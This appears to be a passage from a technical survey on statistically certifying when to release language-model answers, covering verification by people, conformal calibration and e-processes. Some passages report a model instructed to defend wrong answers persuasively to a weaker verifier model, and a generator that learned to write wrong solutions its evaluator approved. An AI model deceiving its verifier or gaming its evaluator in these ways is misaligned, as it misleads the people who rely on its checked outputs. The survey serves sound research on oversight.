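Freivalds' check assumes that whoever does the arithmetic makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to a person questioning a language model about a claim. Their work builds on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover (here, the model) tries to convince a weaker verifier (the person).

One of their examples is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim breaks down into $J$ requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so a random pick finds a failure with probability at least $1/J$. The false-pass bound for one check is therefore $q = 1 - 1/J$.

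People also make mistakes. Let $c$ be a lower bound on the probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. A false claim fails the check with probability at least $c(1-q)$, so it passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1 - q).$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out. The evidence is an e-process, meaning its expected value never exceeds 1 if the claim is false. The person therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, even if the model adapts its answers to all the person's earlier questions.

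With Freivalds' check and perfect arithmetic, the evidence doubles every round. For $\delta = 0.05$ it has to reach 20, which takes five rounds. Zhang and colleagues also allow for human error, using assumed figures. Five rounds then accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. If the same person instead multiplies the matrices directly once, the corresponding figures are 6.2% and 94%. This misses the 5% target because one slip in a long calculation can let a wrong product through.

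The schedule does much worse. With 100 requirements and $c = 0.9$, each passed check multiplies the evidence by only about 1.009, and the organiser needs 332 passes in a row. If every slip makes a check fail, a correct schedule has less than one chance in a trillion of passing them all. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be far better, since without slips it shows for certain whether the schedule is correct. Random checks are efficient when an error affects a large share of the possible checks, as in a matrix product, but an error in the schedule may violate only one requirement in a hundred.

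These guarantees are only as reliable as the figures for $q$ and $c$. The task can supply $q$, as in both examples. The value of $c$ is harder to justify because it has to hold at every point in the conversation, including when the model presents accurate records in a confusing way. An average success rate over many people and tasks isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method with human reviewers.

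The theorem also covers only one review of a fixed claim, and a revised answer starts a new review. For a loop with at most ten revisions, a team could allow each review a tenth of the total error. With Freivalds' check and perfect arithmetic, this raises the number of rounds from five to eight. If the reviewers are human, they would have to be as reliable in the tenth review as in the first.

A language model can't simply replace the person, because nobody has a comparable bound for it. Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The verifier, Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of these answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). These are error rates for two prompts, whereas a false-pass bound would have to cover every argument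 a generator might produce, including those produced after several rounds of feedback from the verifier.

### Certifying the most frequent answer

When no sound check exists, a team can sample the model many times and take the most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) give a method for deciding when the team has enough samples to be confident that an answer is the model's most frequent one. Their method needs no labels because the samples themselves are evidence of how often the model gives each answer.

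CITE tests one target answer $r$, which the user must choose before looking at the samples. It assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that some other answer is at least as likely as $r$. CITE can certify $r$ wrongly in three ways, and it allows each a third of the total error $\varepsilon$, or 1/60 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

The first danger is that a rival the samples have already turned up is really as common as $r$. To rule this out, CITE places imaginary bets against the rival $a$ with the most votes. The stake starts at 1, grows by a factor of $1+\lambda$ whenever the model answers $r$, and shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$ whenever it answers $a$. After $N_r$ votes for the target and $N_a$ for the rival, it is worth

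$$(1+\lambda)^{N_r}(1-\lambda)^{N_a}.$$

If a fixed rival is at least as likely as $r$, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 60 is at most 1/60. With $\lambda = 0.5$, twelve votes for $r$ and one for the rival bring the stake to about 65, which is enough. The best $\lambda$ depends on the unknown probabilities, so CITE uses a weighted average over several values.

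A more popular answer might also not have appeared yet. An answer with probability $u$ stays unseen through $t$ samples with probability $(1-u)^t$, and at most $1/u$ answers can have probability $u$ or more. CITE therefore bounds the probability of any unseen answer by the smallest $u$ for which $(1-u)^t/u \le \varepsilon/3$. This bound is about 42% after 9 samples and just under 10% after 64.

Finally, CITE computes a lower limit on the probability of $r$, and this limit can also be wrong at most 1/60 of the time. CITE certifies $r$ once the stake has reached 60 and the lower limit for $r$ is above the upper limit for unseen answers. If no rival has appeared, only the comparison of limits applies. CITE guarantees that if $r$ isn't the single most likely answer, the probability of ever certifying it is at most $\varepsilon$, no matter how long the sampling goes on or how many different answers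 exist.

Ota and colleagues tested CITE with two open-weight models on competition mathematics, olympiad science and emergency-room triage. They drew 1,000 answers per problem and resampled from them. The figures here are for Qwen3-30B, with the most frequent answer as the target.

| Problems | Certified within 64 samples | Certified within 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-room cases (72) | 98% | 100% |
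| AIME 2026 mathematics (30) | 72% | 94% |
| Olympiad science (10) | 29% | 56% |

The emergency-room cases took about 12 samples on average, because the model nearly always gave the same answer. On the science problems, its answers were spread over many values, and the most frequent answer was often only slightly ahead. When the researchers made the second most frequent answer the target, CITE's average false-certification rate was close to zero on every dataset.

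A release wrapper would have to work around both assumptions. The candidates in a revision loop are not independent, because each one depends on feedback on the previous one. A team could run the whole loop many times from scratch and count how often each final answer appears. To choose a target fairly, it could take the most common answer from a first batch of runs and test it on a second batch. The team would also need to tell when two answers match, which is easy for numbers but hard for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

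None of this helps if the model is consistently wrong. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-30B answered 441 to problem 6 every time and 243 to problem 30 every time. CITE certified each answer after nine samples. The first answer is correct, but the correct answer to problem 30 is 393. Apart from the questions and the numbers, the two records are identical, much like the two worlds of the travel policy.

Problem 30 was one of 6 problems, out of 30, on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong. On problem 15, CITE certified the answer 1 after only about ten samples, though the correct answer is 83. The prompt told the model to solve each problem in under 100 tokens, so it might have done better with more room to reason, but more samples would only have strengthened the certificates for the wrong answers. Ota and colleagues state that their guarantee is separate from correctness and suggest combining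 it with another signal. To turn a certificate into a release error rate, a team would need labels to find out how often certified answers are right.

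## What does a labelled calibration set guarantee for a single answer?

A team that has marked a sample of past answers right or wrong can estimate how often high-scoring answers are wrong. In the simplest setting, each task has one answer with one score, and the wrapper releases the answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Several methods give a guarantee for this setting, but they bound different error rates.

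### A certificate for one threshold

Suppose the team in the earlier example settled on a threshold of 30 out of 30 before looking at the 200 labelled programs. Of the 100 programs that passed all 30 visible tests, 6 were wrong. The team wants a release error rate of at most 10% on new tasks. The observed rate is 6%, but a threshold with a true error rate above 10% could also produce 6 errors in 100 by chance.

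The exact binomial method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, measures how much luck that would take. If the tasks are independent draws from one source, the number of errors among the 100 programs follows a binomial distribution. The method has three steps:

1. Count the labelled examples that reach the threshold, $N$, and the errors among them, $E$.
2. Calculate the probability of seeing $E$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$.
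3. Issue a certificate if this probability is at most $\delta$. Otherwise, release nothing.

For 6 errors in 100 and $\alpha = 0.10$, the probability is 11.7%. This exceeds $\delta = 0.10$, so the team gets no certificate. With 5 errors, the probability would be 5.8%, and the team would get one. Equivalently, 6 errors in 100 give an upper limit of about 10.3% on the true error rate, just above the 10% target.

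If a threshold's true error rate is above $\alpha$, the probability that the calibration set contains few enough errors to certify it is at most $\delta$.

### Searching for a threshold

The team usually doesn't know which threshold to test. If it tests 20, each with a 10% chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate could be far above 10%. The simplest correction is to test each threshold at $\delta/20$, or 0.5%.

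This correction is expensive when labels are scarce. Suppose $m$ labelled examples reach a threshold and none is wrong. At a true error rate of $\alpha$, this happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. With $G$ thresholds, a certificate therefore requires

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \frac{\delta}{G}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge \frac{\log(G/\delta)}{-\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$, one threshold needs at least 22 error-free examples, and a grid of 20 thresholds needs at least 51. Balaji calls this minimum the certification floor. The grid needs about 195 accepted examples if 5% of them are wrong.

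Learn-then-Test is a general framework for choosing a threshold by testing each candidate. The grid above is one version of it. In another version, the team fixes an order, usually from strict to loose, tests each threshold at the full $\delta$ until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. This procedure can certify a threshold whose error rate is above $\alpha$ only if the earliest such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This holds even if the error rate sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter.

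The scan has to start at a threshold that enough examples reach. If only nine reach the strictest one, the first test can't certify any target below about 23%, even with no errors, and the scan stops there.

Conformal risk control bounds an average loss instead. For a release wrapper, the loss is 1 if it releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the joint risk. Let $W(\lambda)$ be the number of wrong answers among $n$ labelled examples that the wrapper would release at threshold $\lambda$. The method uses the lowest threshold for which

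$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

To see why this works, suppose the team could also see the loss on the new task, and chose the lowest threshold that kept the average of all $n+1$ losses at or below $\alpha$. If the tasks are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss would be at most $\alpha$. But the team doesn't know this loss, so the formula uses the worst value, 1. This gives a threshold at least as high, and raising a threshold never adds a wrong release, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

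Conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test can give different results on the same data. At a threshold of 28, the wrapper would have released 140 of the 200 old programs, 21 of them wrong. Conformal risk control with a target of 11% accepts this threshold, because $22/201$ is about 10.9%. But 15% of the released programs were wrong, so Learn-then-Test could not certify a release error rate of at most 11%. Conformal risk control also guarantees only the average over possible calibration sets, whereas Learn-then-Test limits the share of calibration sets that lead to a bad threshold.

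Conformal risk control can't bound the release error rate directly, because that rate doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. A stricter threshold may remove correct answers and leave the wrong ones. Restricting the calculation to accepted examples creates another problem, which *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) explains. If the calibration scores alone set the acceptance cut-off, the accepted calibration examples are no longer exchangeable with the new example, which had no influence on the cut-off. The paper's method includes the new score when setting the cut-off. It then reduces error among accepted cases by returning larger sets of possible labels, which a wrapper that releases a single program can't do.

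### Conformal selection

Conformal selection starts from known errors. If the calibration set contains $n_0$ wrong answers, a new answer with score $s$ gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{known errors with score at least } s\}}{n_0 + 1}.$$

This formula also gave the 14.6% for a perfect score in Cho and Sun's study. Here the known errors are single answers from the same source as the new one. If the new answer is wrong, it is exchangeable with them, so its p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

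For a batch of $m$ answers, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha r/m$, then releases the $r$ answers with the smallest p-values. If the wrapper released every answer with a p-value of at most $t$, at most $tm$ wrong ones would get through on average. If that releases $r$ answers, the wrong share is at most about $tm/r$, and the procedure keeps this at most $\alpha$. This bounds the false discovery rate.

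Suppose there are 25 known errors, a batch of 100 answers and a target of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is $1/26$, so the procedure releases either at least 39 answers or none. If the batch is a single answer, the procedure releases it when at most one of the 25 known errors scored at least as high. The guarantee then covers only the joint risk that the answer is wrong and is released.

More accurate models make this method harder to use because their calibration sets contain fewer known errors. In Balaji's experiments, the calibration sets for one accurate model averaged only six or seven errors. To release any answers, the procedure would have had to release 79, but the test set had only 55, so it never released any. For the least accurate model, with about 108 known errors, it released answers in 79% to 100% of trials, depending on the score.

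### What the labelled examples must be like

All these methods require the labelled tasks and the new ones to be exchangeable, and the binomial certificates require independent draws. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on grade-school mathematics to six other benchmarks of science, common sense and logic, across 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new benchmark was above the target, and in none of the other 27. In the median case, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the overall rate, so the threshold barely reduced it. Picking the best-scoring of several attempts also breaks exchangeability if the calibration examples were single attempts.

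The labels must also be correct, and a model's judgments of its own answers may not be. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026), GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, judged its own answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. It approved 96% of them, but only 79% were correct. A team that used these verdicts as labels would calibrate to an error rate of 4% when the real rate was 21%, and its certificate would cover the judge's approval rather than correctness.

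Finally, the team must choose its tolerance before seeing the scores. Suppose it sets $\alpha = 0.10$, then notices that the answer would also have passed at 0.01, and reports a 1% error guarantee. That guarantee is invalid, because the data influenced the choice of tolerance. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, offer a score that does allow a later choice. Let $f$ be any estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, such as its odds, and let $f_i^*$ be the highest value that a wrong answer received on calibration question $i$. The e-score of a new answer is

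$$\frac{f_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i^*}{(n+1)\, f_{\text{new}}}.$$

With 99 calibration questions whose $f_i^*$ add up to 99, a new answer with odds of 99 to 1 gets an e-score of 0.02, so the user can accept it at any tolerance of 2% or more. The guarantee is that the error indicator (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), divided by the chosen tolerance, averages at most 1. An error at a tolerance of 2% therefore counts five times as much as one at 10%.

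### An average over tasks

The release error rate is an average over tasks. If one release in six involves dates, a wrapper with a 10% rate could be wrong on 50% of those releases and 2% of the rest. Users would prefer a guarantee for their own task, but no method can give a useful one without further assumptions.

To see why, suppose a rule guarantees that, for every possible task, the probability of releasing a wrong answer is at most $\alpha$. Take a task that comes up with probability $p$, and compare two cases that differ only in whether the pipeline's answer to it is right. If the answer is wrong, the rule releases it with probability at most $\alpha$. The $n$ labelled examples are the same in both cases unless they include this task, which happens with probability at most $np$. So if the answer is right, the rule releases it with probability at most $\alpha + np$.

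With 1,000 labels, tasks that each come up one time in a million and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule can release an answer to a given task at most 5.1% of the time. The same argument applies to every task, so the rule must abstain about 95% of the time even if the pipeline is always right. Statisticians proved general versions of this result for prediction sets in the early 2010s.

A team can get separate guarantees for broad groups of tasks, such as those involving dates, if it defines the groups in advance and has enough labels for each. To certify with 90% confidence that a group's error rate is at most 10% at one threshold, the team needs at least 22 accepted examples from that group, even if all of them are correct. For guarantees about anything narrower than these groups, the team has to make an assumption about how errors vary, such as that similar tasks have similar error rates.

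### How many answers must a wrapper withhold?

If the pipeline is wrong more often than the target allows, the wrapper has to abstain on some tasks however many labels it has. Let $\mu$ be the error rate if it released everything, and $p$ the share of tasks on which it releases. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the released answers may be wrong, and at worst all the withheld ones are wrong. So

$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1 - p), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

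For $\mu = 0.24$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, the minimum abstention rate is $0.14/0.90$, or 15.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, 240 are wrong. The wrapper can release 844, of which about 84 may be wrong, and it has to withhold the other 156. (A joint-risk limit of 10% would require it to withhold only 140.)

A wrapper reaches this minimum only if every answer it withholds is wrong, which requires a score that separates wrong answers from correct ones almost perfectly. If the score is unrelated to correctness, 24% of released answers are wrong at every threshold, and the wrapper has to withhold every answer.

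The example comes from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), where a 72-billion-parameter model finds names of people, places and organisations in text. Its loss gives credit for partly correct answers, but the derivation holds for any loss between 0 and 1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, $\mu$ is 0.42 and the minimum rises to 35.6%.

Kotte tested 716 configurations, which combine six open-weight models, eight datasets, up to six scores and four error targets of at most 20%. The tasks were finding names, extracting data in a fixed format called JSON, answering questions and classification. Despite the paper's title, the procedure is the Learn-then-Test scan from strict to loose thresholds, with $\delta = 0.10$. The number of certificates depended on which statistical bound the scan used:

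| Bound | Configurations certified |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, which ignores how much the losses vary | 51 (7.1%) |
| Bernstein, which uses their variance | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting, which builds up evidence one example at a time | 80 (11.2%) |

Most configurations failed because the models were wrong too often. Averaged over models, the loss was 3% for JSON extraction but 33% to 80% on the other seven datasets. To meet a 10% target, a wrapper would therefore have to withhold at least 26% of answers on the easiest of the seven and 78% on the hardest. The scores were also far from perfect. On those seven datasets, the best score ranked a good answer above a bad one 60% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

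Some of the failures are due to the bounds used. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin that depends only on the number of examples, so at a 10% target it needs 150 accepted examples even if none is wrong. The exact binomial method needs 22, but it only works for losses that are 0 or 1.

Looser targets helped somewhat. At a target of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the name-finding configurations, 13% of the question-answering ones and 19% of the classification ones. All 80 certificates issued met their targets on test data from the same dataset, but most thresholds failed when applied to a different one.

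### Certificates from small calibration sets

When experts have to grade each answer, a team may have only a hundred labels. Balaji studied this case with seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded solutions across all experiments. The main tests used grade-school mathematics problems. Each calibration set had 67 to 158 labelled problems, with one solution per problem because solutions to the same problem are not independent.

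At these sizes, a minimum of 51 error-free examples is a large part of the calibration set. One model was wrong on about 9% of problems and had 74 labelled problems. Certifying a 9% error rate with the 20-threshold grid required 58 error-free solutions at the top of the ranking. The set contained about seven wrong solutions, so the score had to place all of them among the bottom 16. At a 5% target the minimum rises to 104 examples, and four of the seven calibration sets were smaller than that.

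Balaji also tested an improved scan. It fixes the thresholds on separate training data, starts at a threshold with enough examples to tolerate a few errors, and tests each threshold at the full $\delta$. The table below averages over 21 model-score combinations, with $\delta = 0.10$, and the release rates include trials that produced no certificate.

| Target error rate | Grid: certificates issued | Grid: answers released | Scan: certificates issued | Scan: answers released |
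|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own error rate | 33% | 21% | 50% | 39% |
| Three-quarters of it | 10% | 5% | 28% | 16% |
| Half of it | 1% | 0.4% | 7% | 3% |

The top row is the easiest test, because releasing everything would roughly meet the target, yet the grid still produced no certificate two times out of three. A black-box wrapper would probably do worse. These scores all use token probabilities or internal states, and the one score that used only the text allowed the release of under 2% of answers at the three-quarters target.

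More labels help if the score is good enough. One simulation had a 16% error rate and a 12% target. When the score ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 76% of the time, about 200 labelled problems were usually enough for a certificate, and about 500 were enough for the wrapper to release half of all solutions. When the score ranked them correctly 66% of the time, even 3,000 labelled problems were not enough to release half.

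### How often is an issued certificate wrong?

Because the guarantee counts trials without a certificate as successes, the certificates that do issue can be wrong more often than $\delta$. Call a certificate wrong if the true error rate at its threshold is above $\alpha$. Since a certificate can only be wrong if it issues,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{issued}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{issued})} \le \frac{\delta}{P(\text{issued})}.$$

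If certificates are issued half the time and $\delta = 0.10$, up to 20% of them can be wrong. If they are issued 10% of the time or less, the bound is 100% and gives no protection.

This worst case can occur. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time and the target error rate is 10%. A procedure could ignore the labels and decide at random. With probability 10% it certifies the release of every answer, and otherwise it abstains. This procedure satisfies the guarantee with $\delta = 0.10$, but every certificate it issues is wrong.

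Sensible procedures can come close to this when the target is out of reach. Balaji simulated 20,000 calibration sets of 78 problems for a model with a 22% error rate and a target of 11%. The grid method issued a certificate for only 0.4% of the sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Wrong certificates occurred in about 0.25% of all sets, far below the permitted 10%. When a certificate was wrong, the true error rate was typically about 12%, only slightly above the 11% target. In an easier setting, where the method issued certificates 56% of the time, only 0.3% of the certificates were wrong.

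A team that keeps collecting fresh calibration sets until one yields a certificate is likely to end up with a wrong certificate. It can reduce this risk by first simulating its procedure to estimate how often it would produce a certificate.

### Two gates for black-box models

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang et al., 2025) describes the Conformal Actuator, which needs only the text of the answers to decide what to release. It samples several answers to a question and turns each into a vector that represents its meaning. An answer's score measures how closely its vector lines up with all the others. With ten answers, the score is 1 if they all have the same meaning and about 0.32 for an answer unrelated to the rest. Conformal risk control then uses labelled answers to set the score threshold for release. Each labelled answer has a loss from 0 to 1 that measures how far it is from the reference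 answers.

At a target of 0.20, this loss was 86% lower among released answers than among withheld ones. The reduction was 46.5% when a language model's grade served as the score, and about 9% when that grade was used with an uncalibrated threshold. However, Pang and colleagues had deliberately mixed noise into the answer sets, and answers unlike the rest are easy to reject with a score based on agreement. If a model repeated the same mistake, its wrong answers would score well. The guarantee also covers only the joint risk, not the release error rate.

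Mouzouni's certificate samples ten answers to each question from the model, groups matching answers and ranks them by frequency. On each labelled question, it records the rank of the first acceptable answer. If none of the ten is acceptable, it records the position just after the last answer on the list, which stands for "none of these". With $n$ labelled questions, the cut-off $M$ is the $k$-th smallest recorded rank, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. For a new question, the method returns the first $M$ entries on the list. If the questions are exchangeable, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the returned set either contains an acceptable answer or includes the "none of these" flag.

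These are the results for GPT-4.1 with $\alpha = 0.10$:

| Benchmark | Cut-off $M$ | Most frequent answer correct | Acceptable answer or flag in set | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (general questions) | 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 2 | 79.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 2 | 76.8% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
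| HumanEval (programming) | 2 | 64.6% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

The guarantee held on all five, but on three of them it would be of little use for releasing answers. With a cut-off of 2, if all ten answers agree, the set contains that answer plus the flag. If they disagree, the set contains the two most frequent answers and no flag. A wrapper that releases only single, unflagged answers would therefore abstain on every question, even when all ten answers agree and are correct. With a cut-off of 1, it would release everything, so neither cut-off separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. On HumanEval, the method also groups programs by running the unit tests, which a wrapper normally wouldn't have at release time.

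The certificate is more useful for deciding whether to use a model for a type of task. To inform that decision, Mouzouni reports a reliability level, the number of labelled questions for which the model's most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by $n+1$. Across five models and five benchmarks, this level ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. The 95% lower confidence limits were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below these levels.

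## Why do repeated attempts break a one-shot guarantee?

The guarantees in the previous section cover a task with one answer and one score. A loop scores many answers to the same task and can stop at the first one that gets a high score. Suppose a task is infeasible and each wrong answer has a 5% chance of a misleadingly high score. With one attempt, the chance of a false release is 5%. With ten independent attempts, the chance that no score is misleading is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the chance of a false release is about 40%.

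The release error rate rises too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible, and each attempt on the other 800 has a 90% chance of producing a correct answer that passes the check and a 10% chance of failing it. With one attempt per task, the wrapper releases 720 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so 1.4% of releases are wrong. With up to ten attempts, it releases almost 800 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so 9% are wrong.

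### The result on naive stopping

Cho and Sun prove a general version of this. Their naive wrapper computes a p-value $p_t$ at each step, as if the loop had only that step, and releases as soon as $p_t \le \alpha$. Suppose that on an infeasible task the chance of this at step $t$ is at least $c_t$, whatever happened earlier. Then

$$P(\text{release by step } T \mid F = 0) \ge 1 - e^{-(c_1 + \dots + c_T)}.$$

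A loop that has not yet released gets past step $t$ without releasing with probability at most $1 - c_t$. It therefore gets past all $T$ steps with probability at most $\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - c_t) \le e^{-\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t}$. With $c_t = 0.05$, the chance of a false release is at least 39% after ten steps and 95% after sixty. If the $c_t$ add up to infinity, as they do when $c_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, a loop with no step limit will eventually make a false release.

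The result requires a fresh chance of error at every step. If a generator resubmits the same wrong program ten times and the tests don't change, ten attempts are no riskier than one. The total risk also can't exceed the sum of the risks at each step, so ten steps at 5% each carry a total risk of at most 50%.

Because of that upper limit, the team can use the Bonferroni correction, the same fix as for a grid of thresholds. To keep the total at 10% over ten attempts, the wrapper releases only when a p-value is at most 0.01. But the team has to fix the number of attempts in advance, and a single score has to meet that cutoff by itself. In Cho and Sun's coding study, even a perfect score has a p-value of about 0.146, so this rule would never release anything.

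### Learning from feedback

In a revision loop, the generator also receives feedback, so later attempts may get better at scoring well without getting better at the task. If the chance of a misleading score starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt, reaching 50% on the tenth, the chance of a false release across all ten is 97%. Correcting for the number of attempts doesn't solve this, because the p-value for the tenth attempt is invalid even on its own.

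*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three ways a system can exploit an evaluator's mistakes: selecting among outputs, revising a persistent prompt, and updating the model's weights. Which method is most vulnerable to these mistakes depends partly on where they lie, so the methods cannot be ranked only by how far each one moves the system.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) updated a generator's weights using an evaluator's answers to questions about the generator's solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the generator had learned to write wrong solutions that got a "Yes" from the evaluator. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. A release loop doesn't update the generator's weights and may last only ten rounds, so the generator has far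 less opportunity to learn the evaluator's weaknesses.

### Picking the best of 32 solutions

Balaji tested the effect of extra attempts without feedback. Two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B, each wrote at least 32 solutions per problem to grade-school mathematics problems, 149 for one model and 243 for the other. Balaji set a release threshold using single solutions to half of the problems. The target was each model's error rate on earlier problems, 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. On the other half of the problems, he applied the same threshold to the highest-scoring of $n$ solutions.

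The "confidence" score uses token probabilities, and the "probe" is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal states. The middle columns give the error rate among accepted answers divided by the target rate, so a value above 1 means the error rate exceeds the target.

| Model and score | One solution | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Splits with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 3% |
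| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 5% |

In the worst case, about 15% of accepted answers were wrong, against a target of 10%. The evidence is weak because most of the 1,000 random splits of the problems produced no certificate, and the rest reused the same few problems. The missing certificates also kept the share of all splits with an error rate above the target at or below 5.6%, so someone checking only that figure would not have noticed the excess errors.

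Selecting from more attempts also sometimes lowered accuracy. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the chosen answer's accuracy peaked at $n = 2$ and was about three percentage points lower at $n = 32$. Accuracy kept improving as $n$ grew only with the probe on Qwen3.5-4B.

Calibrating on answers chosen in the same way restores the guarantee, because those answers are exchangeable with future ones. For each calibration problem, the team generates 32 solutions, picks the one with the highest score and labels only that one. However, at $n = 32$, the wrapper released at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, the release rate rose from 9% to 22%, because picking the best of 32 had lowered the model's error rate to 12%, below the 16% target.

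### When another repair does harm

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops that do use feedback. Their stopping rule, VRR-Stop, asks whether one more repair is likely to help. Let $b$ be the estimated probability that the current answer is right, $r$ the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and $d$ the chance that it breaks a right one. Another repair changes the probability of a right answer by

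$$(1 - b)\,r - b\,d.$$

The rule stops when this is zero or negative, which happens once $b$ reaches $r/(r+d)$. In each round the evaluator votes eight times on the current answer, and Bayes' rule updates $b$. The rule estimates the evaluator's error rates from unlabelled votes. It estimates $r$ and $d$ from up to 300 labelled pairs, each made up of an answer before repair and the answer after it.

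In an ordinary loop on grade-school mathematics, $r$ was 0.42 and $d$ was 0.02, so repairs were worthwhile until $b$ reached about 95%. A stress test gave the repairer a corrupted copy of the problem, while the evaluator saw the original. In one case, "every 10 minutes" became "every 17 minutes". In this test $r$ was 0.32 and $d$ was 0.79, so the rule stopped repairs once $b$ reached about 29%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right should therefore be repaired in the first loop but left alone in the second.

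The table gives the percentage of final answers that were right. The fallback rule keeps the old answer unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes.

| Loop | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, stress test | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

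In the Qwen stress test, VRR-Stop beat always making five repairs by 60.6 percentage points, using 0.72 repairs on average. Much of that gap comes from the corrupted problem statements. Compared with making no repairs, the gain was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 4.8. In the ordinary loop, always making five repairs worked best.

The estimates failed when Llama was the evaluator. Llama accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes barely distinguished the two. From the unlabelled votes, the method estimated that Llama rejected 8% of right answers, when the true figure was 61%. As a result, VRR-Stop repaired many answers that it should have kept.

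VRR-Stop is designed to make the final answer as accurate as possible, but it always returns an answer. In the Qwen stress test, 27.8% of its answers were wrong. A release guarantee needs a rule that can abstain and a limit on error that holds however long the loop runs.

### Evidence as a betting game

An e-process, like the evidence that a human reviewer builds up in Zhang and colleagues' method, provides such a limit. In full, it is a measure $E_t$ that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, if the null hypothesis is true, satisfies

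$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau] \le 1$$

for every stopping time $\tau$. Cho and Sun use a slightly stricter definition, in which the expected value after the next step is never higher than the current value, whatever has happened so far.

This is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1, can't borrow and has no bets that are favourable on average. No plan for when to stop can raise the expected final wealth above $1. The gambler may still get lucky, but a large fortune must be unlikely. In a release wrapper, the evidence corresponds to the gambler's wealth, and the bets are against the null hypothesis that the task is infeasible. If the evidence grows large, either the null hypothesis is false or something improbable has happened.

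Ville's inequality, from 1939, puts a number on this. If the null hypothesis is true,

$$P\left(E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at some step } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

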